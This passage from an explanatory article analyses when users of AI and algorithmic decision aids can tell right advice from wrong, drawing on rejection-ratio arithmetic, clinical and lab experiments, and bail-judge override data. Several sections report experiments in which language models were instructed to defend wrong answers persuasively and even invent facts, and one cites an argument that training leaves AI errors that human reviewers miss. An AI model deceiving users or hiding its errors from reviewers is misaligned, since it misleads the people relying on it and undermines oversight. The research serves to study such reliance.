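| 0.90 | 13.5 | 6 | 6 points |
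| 0.95 | 28.5 | 12.7 | 3 points |
| 0.99 | 149 | 66 | 0.6 points |

A ratio of 66 allows very few false alarms. In 10,000 cases, an aid with 99% accuracy gives wrong advice 100 times. A user who catches 50 of those errors breaks even if they also reject 75 of the 9,900 correct recommendations, and ends up with fewer correct answers if they reject more. The user from the first example, with curves one standard deviation apart, can add almost nothing here. Even with a 95% accurate aid and *r* at 0.6, that user does best by rejecting about three recommendations in 1,000, which yields fewer than three additional correct answers in 10,000 cases.

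Results from medical diagnosis suggest how well users may already need to tell right advice from wrong. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that act as a panel of physicians, asking questions and ordering tests one step at a time. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

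If those physicians used the system as a decision aid, they would need a rejection ratio of about 8.7 on the complex cases and 4.5 on the emergency cases to do better than by accepting all its diagnoses. A physician who rejected 60% of the system's wrong diagnoses could therefore reject no more than about 7% of its correct ones on the complex cases and 13% on the emergency cases. Physicians without reference materials solved 22% of the complex cases, so they would need a ratio of about 17 on those cases.

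These figures assume that errors are independent and that *r* equals the physicians' own accuracy, as if considering the system's diagnosis neither took up their time nor gave them ideas. Lost time would raise the rejection ratio they need. That ratio might be lower for a physician who rejected the diagnosis but used the tests the system had ordered. The study compared the physicians with the system and did not test them as its users, so it provides the ratio they would need but not their actual ratio.

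The cases were also simulated in writing. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that when a patient's file lacked an answer, the program supplying information could make one up, and that the emergency cases came only from patients whom the hospital later admitted. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them. Because odds are so sensitive near the top of the scale, scoring errors of that kind can greatly change the estimate of how well a user must tell right advice from wrong. The comparison still gives a fair idea of how well a generalist must do so on hard written cases, though a physician with a patient in the room may know things that no file contains.

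### Knowing oneself instead of the aid

A user may have little idea when the aid is wrong but a good idea of which problems they can solve themselves. Lehner and colleagues give this user a third equation. The user looks at the problem first, keeps it if they expect to succeed, and otherwise hands it over and accepts whatever the aid recommends. With *k* for the share of the problems they would get right that they keep, and *m* for the share of the problems they would get wrong that they keep, it is:

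accuracy = *k*·*u* + *a*·[(1 − *k*)·*u* + (1 − *m*)·(1 − *u*)]

The formula printed in the paper leaves out the problems that the user would have got wrong and rightly hands over, but the arithmetic beneath it includes them. Suppose the user predicts their own success or failure correctly 70% of the time, so *k* is 0.7 and *m* is 0.3. Of 100 problems, they would solve 60 alone, and they keep 42 of those. They hand over the other 18, along with 28 of the 40 they would have got wrong. The aid solves 70% of these 46, or about 32. The user keeps the remaining 12 problems and gets them wrong. Together, the user and the aid solve 74.2% of the problems, more than the user's 60% or the aid's 70% alone.

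The same 70% skill at judging the aid's advice gave an accuracy of only 65.8%. The two equations assume different accuracies for the user's own work, so comparing their results is not a fair test of whether knowing oneself is worth more than knowing the aid. In the second equation, the user's accuracy falls to 40% after rejecting advice, while in the third, Lehner and colleagues assume for simplicity that deciding whether to use the aid takes no time, so the user keeps their full 60%.

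To compare the two on equal terms, let *r* equal *u* and let *s* stand for the skill in both, so that *h* and *k* are *s* while *f* and *m* are 1 − *s*. The second equation becomes:

*s*·*a* + *u*·[(1 − *s*)·*a* + *s*·(1 − *a*)] = *s*·(*a* + *u*) + (1 − 2*s*)·*a*·*u*

The third becomes:

*s*·*u* + *a*·[(1 − *s*)·*u* + *s*·(1 − *u*)] = *s*·(*a* + *u*) + (1 − 2*s*)·*a*·*u*

Swapping *a* and *u* does not change the result, which is 0.742 either way when *s* is 0.7. The whole difference in the original examples comes from the 42 in every 100 recommendations that the user rejects. Each rejection lowers the user's accuracy on that case by 20 percentage points, or 8.4 points overall.

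The threshold for beating the aid also has the same form. A user who judges themselves needs *k*/*m* to exceed odds(*a*)/odds(*u*), which is 1.6 here. The user's ratio of 2.33 is well above that. The user who judged the advice had the same ratio but needed to exceed 3.5, because of the lost time.

In practice, the order of work may still matter. A doctor can often tell in seconds whether a case is familiar, whereas finding the flaw in a recommendation can take minutes, so sorting the cases first helps under a deadline. But a user who has handed a problem over accepts the aid's answer even when it is plainly absurd, a drawback the equation does not show.

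Lehner and colleagues expect users who can judge both the aid and themselves to do better still, but they don't work out an example. The first example, with a 70% aid and *r* at 0.4, can illustrate this. If the advice looks wrong, its chance of being correct drops to 50%, which is still better than the user's 40%. If instead the user feels sure of their own answer, and such feelings are right 70% of the time, their chance rises to 61%, which is still worse than the aid's 70%. Neither signal alone justifies rejecting the advice. When both occur together, the user's answer has a 61% chance of being correct, against 50% for the advice. If the signals are independent, that happens in about 19% of cases, and rejecting the advice only in those cases raises accuracy to 72%.

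### Can a weaker solver spot a stronger one's errors?

All of this matters only if users can tell right advice from wrong. Lehner and colleagues think anyone who says users can do this must prove it. They argue that assuming users can amounts to claiming that the less accurate problem solver can outperform the more accurate one before doing any independent work on the problem.

The paper's first example is evidence against this, because the user tells right advice from wrong quite well and still scores four points below the aid. There is no paradox in a weaker solver catching some of the aid's mistakes, since that doesn't make the solver better than the aid overall. A user outperforms the aid only if their ability to tell right advice from wrong exceeds the required threshold.

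It need not be surprising if a user can tell right advice from wrong well enough, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two factors of a number may take years, but multiplying them to check the result takes moments. *The Future of Facts* (2026) relates this gap to the difference between recognising something and recalling it, and to the P versus NP problem in computer science, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

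Experiments on language models show the gap between solving and checking in less tidy tasks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard math problems and then judged each step of their own work. On all but a few problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would be right as often as the solver, so doing better requires a rejection ratio above the odds that a step is correct. *Hard2Verify* draws the hopeful conclusion that a checker may not have to be as capable as the model it checks.

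How much easier it is to check advice than to produce it depends on the kind of error. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that checking is not always easier, and lists errors that are easy to detect, such as faulty arithmetic, breaches of a formal specification and claims that contradict a cited source. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect, presumably because a missing premise, unlike a contradiction, does not appear in the text. For example, a recommendation can overlook a possible disease without containing a false statement.

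More capable solvers also seem to make fewer of the errors that are easy to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. One of the larger models, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The weak models contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while the strong ones tended to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

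A checker that catches 17% of wrong solutions can still be useful. If it rejected only 1% of correct solutions, it would be 17 times as likely to reject a wrong solution as a correct one. But the stronger the solver, the higher this ratio must be for checking to help, and Zhou and colleagues found that checking added little to the accuracy of the strongest solvers. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports a similar trend in medical answers. An automated detector found fewer of the stronger models' errors, although answer length explained about 35% to 43% of the gap.

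Two other findings from Zhou and colleagues support the 1989 presumption. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions, and the checkers often worked by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. On hard problems, in 39% of the cases where a checker wrongly rejected a correct solution, its own solution contained a mistake. If a checker has to solve the problem first, checking is not much easier than solving. These were tests of models published in 2025, and people may check in other ways, but a doctor who forms a diagnosis and compares it with the software's does much the same thing.

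Training could make an AI system's errors even harder for people to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when human reviewers correct a system's mistakes during training, the remaining mistakes will resemble those the reviewers miss. This is an argument about AI systems doing research, not a measurement, but it would apply to any aid that developers improve with the judgments of people like its users. For such an aid, *f* could rise along with *a*.

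The presumption is therefore reasonable when user and aid have the same information and checking an answer means working it out again. It is much weaker when the user can check an answer quickly, and it fails when the user knows something the aid does not. Peng and colleagues mention that two parties' predictions may differ because their information differs, and a user can have information the aid lacks without being the better solver. Suppose an aid is right in 95% of cases and a doctor in 60%, but in 2% of cases the doctor knows a decisive fact missing from the record, such as that the patient never took the prescribed drug. In those cases the aid is right 30% of the time and the doctor 90%. If the doctor overrides the aid only in those cases, the rejection ratio is about 44 and joint accuracy rises to 96.2%.

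## What experiments show about people's ability to spot wrong advice

Lehner and colleagues chose the acceptance rates in their examples for illustration, but later researchers have measured such rates in experiments. In many of these experiments, people answer alone before they see the advice. When the advice contradicts their answer, they can mistakenly abandon a correct answer or keep a wrong one when the advice is correct. Over many disagreements, the rates of these two mistakes show how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

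### Discrimination and leaning

Signal detection theory turns *h* and *f*, the shares of correct and wrong advice that a person accepts, into separate measures of discrimination and of a general leaning to accept or reject. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance in standard deviations between the bell curves for correct and wrong advice. The leaning, written *c*, reflects how good any advice has to look before the person accepts it:

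*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½·[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A positive *c* means the person leans towards rejecting advice, and a negative *c* means they lean towards accepting it.

Suppose a person accepts 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. Since *z*(0.34) is −0.41 and *z*(0.20) is −0.84, *d′* is 0.43, which indicates weak discrimination, and *c* is +0.63, which indicates a clear leaning towards rejection. Someone with the same discrimination and no leaning would accept 58% of correct advice and 42% of wrong advice.

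### Ten datasets in which people were too reluctant

Berger and colleagues found these average rates in ten datasets from earlier experiments, counting only cases where the AI contradicted the person's own answer. The datasets contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Doctors judged skin lesions and colonoscopy videos. Other participants tried to spot deepfakes, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was correct in 77% of cases on average.

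The AI and the person disagreed in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases the AI was right and the person wrong, and in 13% it was the other way round. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. The following table applies these averages to 100 cases. It assumes that people kept any answer the AI agreed with, which adds 56 correct answers to every row. The last row shows an alternative method that Berger and colleagues propose:

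| | Correct answers when only the AI was right at first (21 cases) | Correct answers when only the person was right at first (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person works alone | 0 | 13 | 69 |
| Person considers the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 73.5 |
| Always side with the AI | 21 | 0 | 77 |
| Second person breaks ties | 14.9 | 6.1 | 77 |

Advice raised people's scores by about 4.5 points over what they achieved alone, but they would have scored about 3.5 points higher still if they had always followed the AI.

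Their reluctance to accept the AI's answers accounts for all of that loss. If the bell curves are a fair description, people with this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would have done best by accepting about 91% of the AI's correct answers and 82% of its wrong ones. They would then have scored 77.5, half a point more than the AI. If they could have told right from wrong perfectly, they would have scored 90. So being more willing to accept the AI's answers would have been enough to match it, but to beat it by a useful margin they would have had to be much better at telling which answers were wrong.

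The averages combine different situations. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they could have gained a great deal just by accepting more advice. With book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their leaning was already close to neutral, and only a large improvement in discrimination would have helped much. Berger and colleagues found no systematic differences in discrimination or leaning between high and low performers, so being good at the task did not seem to make people better at using advice.

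For four of the datasets, Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people switched answers, because one group had answered with advice and another without. The AI systems are also old. The hotel-review system was a simple classifier based on which words a review contained, and the rearrest predictions came from a regression formula that was right in 67% of cases. The only chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, was right about only 52% of headlines, mostly because it was unsure about many true ones, which the researchers counted as errors. People may find it harder to reject the wrong answers of current models, which make fewer obvious mistakes.

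### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger and colleagues suggest not showing people the advice at all. In their method, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this by combining the AI's answers with answers that pairs of people had given without advice.

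The method was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). It improved accuracy because the second person accepted more of the AI's correct answers. They sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, more than twice as often as people who had to abandon their own first answer. They were worse at catching the AI's errors, overruling it in only 47% of the disagreements where it was wrong, compared with 80% for people defending their own first answer. Accuracy still rose overall because the AI was usually right.

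A second person has to judge from 20% of cases, for experienced endoscopists, to 49%, for hotel reviews. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases. In the five studies where the same people worked with and without advice, low performers scored 17 points higher when paired with a high performer than with AI advice. People paired with a low performer scored one to three points lower than with AI advice.

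The tie-break method fails when people are poor at the task, because the tie-breaker's choice is then little better than chance. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy beat the method by six points.

A comparison with the AI alone is less favourable to the method. On the averages above, breaking ties gives 77 correct answers out of 100, the same as always siding with the AI, which needs no people at all. If everyone's errors were independent, the tie-break would beat the AI whenever

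odds(*u*)² > odds(*a*)

where *u* is the accuracy of each person and *a* that of the AI. The square appears because two people must both be right to overrule a wrong AI, and both be wrong to overrule a correct one. People who are right 69% of the time would pass this test against a 77% AI and reach nearly 81% with it. They fall short of that because people tend to be wrong on the same cases as the AI. Against an AI that is right 95% of the time, each person would need an accuracy of more than 81% even if errors were independent.

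Berger and colleagues give two reasons besides accuracy to involve people. The European AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses, and a human expert can be held responsible for a decision. With their method, at least one person has independently reached the answer that is adopted. A hospital that is not allowed to let software decide alone could reasonably use this method even if it is no more accurate than the software.

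### When overrides are right more often than wrong

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out how disagreements must be resolved for a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone. They first assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. The pair then beats the AI only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong, because the pair and the AI give the same answer in every other case. To beat the unaided person, the person's switches to the AI's answer must also be right more often than wrong. If the AI is more accurate than the unaided person, meeting the condition on overrides guarantees that the pair beats both.

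The condition on overrides is the rejection-ratio condition in counts, which makes it easy to check. By Berger and colleagues' averages, people overrode the AI correctly in 10.4 of every 100 cases and wrongly in 13.9. Only 43% of their overrides were right, and they did worse than the AI.

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors had diagnosed cases alone and then with AI advice. Three showed complementarity. The acceptance rates and *d′* in this table follow from the published counts:

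| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Correct opposing advice accepted | Wrong opposing advice accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% | 0.3 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% | 0.8 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 0.7 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% | 0.6 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% | 0.3 |
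| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% | 1.1 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% | 2.2 |

In the first four studies, between 39% and 49% of overrides were right, compared with between 59% and 83% in the last three, which showed complementarity. The inflammation study was almost evenly split, with 336 right overrides and 350 wrong ones.

Doctors in all seven studies accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice, so they had some discrimination. But complementarity did not require much of it. Doctors judging ulcerative colitis had about the lowest discrimination in the table, yet they did better with the AI than either did alone. Doctors reading heart tracings had more than twice as much discrimination, but their accuracy with the AI was four points below the AI's alone. The colitis doctors had an advantage because they were more accurate than the AI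 to begin with. Even if they had overridden it at random, 55% of their overrides would have been right. A finding of complementarity is therefore poor evidence that users are good at spotting wrong advice, unless one also knows how accurate the users and the AI were alone.

### The "dominance trap"

The AI was more accurate than the doctors in all four studies without complementarity and less accurate in the other three. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They suggest that when an AI is clearly better, people come to rely on it too much and stop correcting it, so the pair loses the benefit of human judgment.

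Their own counts do not support this explanation. In the four studies without complementarity, doctors overrode the AI in 68% to 87% of disagreements, compared with 47% to 73% in the three studies with it. The doctors reading knee MRIs rejected 84% of the correct advice that contradicted them. Their accuracy would have been 80% instead of 77% if they had never overridden the AI.

A better explanation is that a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct. When doctors and AI disagreed about a knee, the AI was right in 284 cases and the doctor in 223, so random overrides would have been right 44% of the time. The doctors' overrides were right 46% of the time. To outperform their AI, these doctors needed to be better than the colitis doctors at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but they were about equally good at it. People do sometimes defer so much that they stop correcting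 errors, as the mammogram readers described in *Augmentation or erosion?* seem to have done, but that did not happen in these four studies.

The very high discrimination in the X-ray study is based on seven orthopaedists, 12 images and fewer than 300 decisions. The colorectal data are also among Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, so the two analyses are not fully independent. According to Berger and colleagues, the endoscopists in the colorectal experiment watched each video again, with advice, at least two weeks after their first diagnosis. Some of them probably changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI, since they changed 418 diagnoses that already matched the AI's. The rates at which they accepted wrong advice (36%) and correct advice (77%) are therefore both likely to be somewhat too high.

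In five of the seven studies the researchers simulated the AI, so for those five the age of the technology matters less than how realistic the invented errors were. The X-ray and colorectal studies used real systems, and doctors were best at telling right advice from wrong in those two. With so few studies this could be chance, but a real system's mistakes may also look odder to a specialist than the plausible ones researchers invent.

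### How advice influences a quick decision

*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports an experiment on how people combine advice with what they see. The 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close to each other, either alone or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. They were more accurate with the aid when it was right, but less accurate and slower when it was wrong.

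The researchers explain these results with a model in which evidence for each possible answer builds up until there is enough to choose one. Advice slows the build-up of evidence for the answer it contradicts. If the aid reports a conflict, for example, a participant takes longer to become convinced that the aircraft are safe. Because advice adds no evidence of its own in this model, participants had to take in some information from the display before they could answer.

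This model fits the experiment closely. In it, people do something between checking advice and blindly copying it. The advice holds back the answer it contradicts, whether or not the advice is right, so people can only tell right advice from wrong by using the display. If two aircraft are obviously far apart, that evidence can overcome a false warning, but in a borderline case the advice may decide the answer. Advice from a 90% reliable aid holds back a wrong answer nine times for every time it holds back a correct one.

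The slower responses to wrong advice are also some direct evidence of the lost time that Lehner and colleagues assumed. But these were quick, repetitive judgments, and the delay may be quite different for a doctor who reads a page of reasoning before rejecting a diagnosis.

### What hundreds of experiments show on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in tasks that called for a decision. Combinations tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was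 better, as in the seven clinical studies.

The 2026 review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* gives an example from that meta-analysis in which people alone were right in 55% of cases, the AI alone in 73% and the two together in 69%. With the AI's advice, people gained 14 of the 18 percentage points they could have gained by copying it every time. According to MIT Sloan, one member of the research team said many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better than either alone.

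Most of the AI systems in those experiments classified or predicted things and did not generate text. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is a meta-analysis of generative AI in which AI agents find the studies, extract the numbers and update the results. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

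The loss has not disappeared with newer AI and might even have grown, although the two intervals overlap and the experiments differ in many ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, and researchers who run such a test may be studying unusual tasks. The benchmark is also slightly unfair to the combination, because when people and AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in a given experiment often does so partly by luck.

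The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in the 2026 figures were probably already out of date. People checked the automated work on only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which may be a useful pattern, but this comparison was exploratory and does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

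These meta-analyses measure how well people and AI perform together, but not how well people spot wrong advice. A team can do worse than the AI alone because people can't tell which advice is wrong or because they reject too much advice of every kind. *Confirmation bias* (2025) looks more closely at people judging answers with help from a language model. Participants moved less strongly towards the model's guess when it was wrong, a sign that they had some ability to spot wrong advice, but there was no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone. Those who recovered from a wrong guess had often asked probing questions until the model contradicted itself, or pieced together the right answer from several of its replies.

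### Language models told to give wrong answers

Good models rarely make errors, so researchers who study how people respond to such errors often plant some. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind before the right one. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer about half of the time and confidently defend the tempting wrong answer the rest of the time.

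Participants opened the chat for a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice, which gives a *d′* of 0.62 and a *c* of −1.14. They distinguished correct from wrong advice only slightly better than the average in Berger and colleagues' datasets, but they were too willing to take advice, whereas the earlier participants were too reluctant.

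People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the model solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, so the effect when they did consult it must have been about twice as large, with a gain of roughly 46 percentage points from correct advice and a loss of roughly 27 from wrong advice. Access to the model also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%.

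Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer without scrutiny instead of thinking for themselves. The 79.8% figure overstates how often this happened, because the planted errors were mistakes people tend to make anyway. A participant who had already thought of the tempting answer and then saw the model give it would count as having followed wrong advice. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

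Accepting most of the advice was a reasonable policy here too. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with access to the model solved about 51%, compared with 46% for people alone and about 50% for the model alone. The model was wrong about half the time but still helped slightly, because people working alone were wrong more often. They could not have known this, and accepting most of the advice would have lowered the scores of people who were good at the puzzles.

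A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed 67% of the correct advice and 72% of the wrong advice, while people without a time limit followed 80% of the correct advice and 75% of the wrong advice. Time pressure seemed to make people worse at telling correct advice from wrong, but the difference could be due to chance. Even without the limit, people could barely tell them apart (*d′* was only about 0.2), so there was little room for a decline. In a third experiment, some participants received a small payment for correct answers and immediate feedback on each answer. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the other participants rejected 20%.

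Professional training does not prevent such errors. In a trial of 44 Pakistani physicians, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment, than those who received sound ones. But the doctors given planted errors also received sound advice on three cases, and roughly 30% of physicians never consulted the model. Allowing for both, the loss from reading a wrong recommendation would be about 40 points. No group worked without advice, so the trial can't show how much worse a wrong recommendation is than none. A follow-up with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt meant to make doctors more careful.

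Whether people commit to an answer before getting advice probably explains part of the difference in how much they rely on the advice. People who have already committed to an answer may defend it, while people who open a chat window are often looking for an answer they don't have. But a recent set of experiments shows that people can also give up a stated answer very readily.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time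 or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, which was about a question the student had felt unsure of, it always argued against the student's answer.

In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after every conversation with the model. In the fifth conversation, 95% of students switched to the model's answer if it had always been right, but so did 61% if it had been wrong four times in a row. Across all groups, the model persuaded 82% of students when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not detect any ability to tell right advice from wrong. Students' accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

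These conditions were close to a worst case. The model produced the most persuasive arguments it could for its wrong answers, which makes errors harder to spot than when they are unintended. People also began with almost no confidence in their own answers, so they had little to judge the advice against. Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones when people were already very confident.

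Feedback taught the students how far to trust the adviser in general. The adviser that was always wrong persuaded them in 56% of disagreements at the start, but in only 35% by the fourth conversation. Their overall willingness to follow advice changed, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong (discrimination, in signal detection terms) did not visibly improve. Without feedback, they did not learn how far to trust the adviser either. An adviser that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right.

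## Records of professionals who overrode a formula

Professionals often know things about a case that a participant in a laboratory experiment could not. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described the kind of knowledge that justifies ignoring a formula. Suppose a formula based on a man's age, occupation and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that he broke his leg this morning should predict that he will stay at home. The formula does not include broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it probably contained none.

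The example comes from *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, in which Meehl compared two ways of forecasting what people will do. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the evidence about a person and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the evidence in the same way every time. Meehl found about twenty comparisons of the two, and the clinicians hardly ever did better. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, summarise more than 60 years of such research and reach much the same conclusion about unstructured professional judgment. (This is Thomas Cohen, not the Marvin Cohen of the 1989 paper.)

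Some psychologists objected to statistical prediction in principle. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. That is true if the observer knows something else relevant about him, but an observer who departs from the 80% without such knowledge will be wrong more often.

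A broken leg justifies overriding the formula because it is a plain fact that the formula leaves out, and it almost determines the outcome by itself. Few facts about people are like that, and a professional who looks for them will also mistake many other facts for them. Suppose a yes-or-no formula is right in 90% of ordinary cases but in only 5% of broken-leg cases. An observer who overrides the formula for ten real broken legs gains nine correct predictions on average. Each override for an imagined broken leg loses 0.8 of a correct prediction on average, so twelve of them more than cancel the gain.

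In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl warned in *Science* that clinicians who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones. They thought clinicians who overrode the formula less often might do better than it, but said nobody had tested this adequately.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts and employers keep records of overrides that could help to test whether overriding a formula improves decisions, but these records are hard to interpret. When a judge detains a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Employers similarly don't find out how an applicant with a good test score would have done the job if a manager turned the applicant down.

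Leaving out cases with unseen outcomes biases the comparison, because professionals do not choose those cases at random. Guessing the missing outcomes does little to settle the comparison. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested two extreme assumptions for a set of bail judges, that none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved and that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98% under these assumptions.

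Professionals may also have aims that the formula does not score. A manager might hire someone who is likely to leave soon but works unusually fast. This override looks like a mistake if the researcher measures only how long people stay.

### Bail judges

Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decide whether defendants go free until trial. The judges see a score from 1 to 6 for the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode the recommendation in 18% of them, detaining 12% of the defendants recommended for release and releasing 54% of those recommended for detention.

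A judge may override the algorithm simply because they are more lenient or stricter than the people who set its cutoff. To control for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 85% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

Angelova and colleagues still needed to know how many of that 85% would have missed court or committed a new offence, including the people the judge had detained. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants. For everyone below a given risk score, the researchers plotted the share each judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. Some judges released nearly everyone in the group. The researchers extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate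 the misconduct rate for the whole group, then repeated this for other scores to get the algorithm's results at every release rate they needed.

The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% (with a standard error of 14 points) did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random.

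Among defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a misconduct rate of about 9% among the people they detained, had they been released. That estimate is very uncertain, but it is no evidence that the judges were detaining the riskier defendants. Angelova and colleagues conclude that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate. The number of incidents would still have risen slightly, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

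Bail is a good setting for this kind of study because the law in this city gives judges only one aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Judges might still worry more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. With this weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share was at least 74% in every subgroup of defendants they examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. The weaker judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

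Other research suggests that judges do pursue their own aims. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes pretrial hearings in which judges, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive conditions. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, perhaps because judges expected less blame if the defendant later offended. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, adds that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same.

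A judge who detains a low-risk defendant to avoid blame may have predicted the risk correctly. Angelova and colleagues accept that hidden aims like this could explain some of the poor results, but they consider it unlikely. Such an override is harmful by the aim the law sets, whether it comes from a hidden aim or a poor prediction.

### The judges who did better than the algorithm

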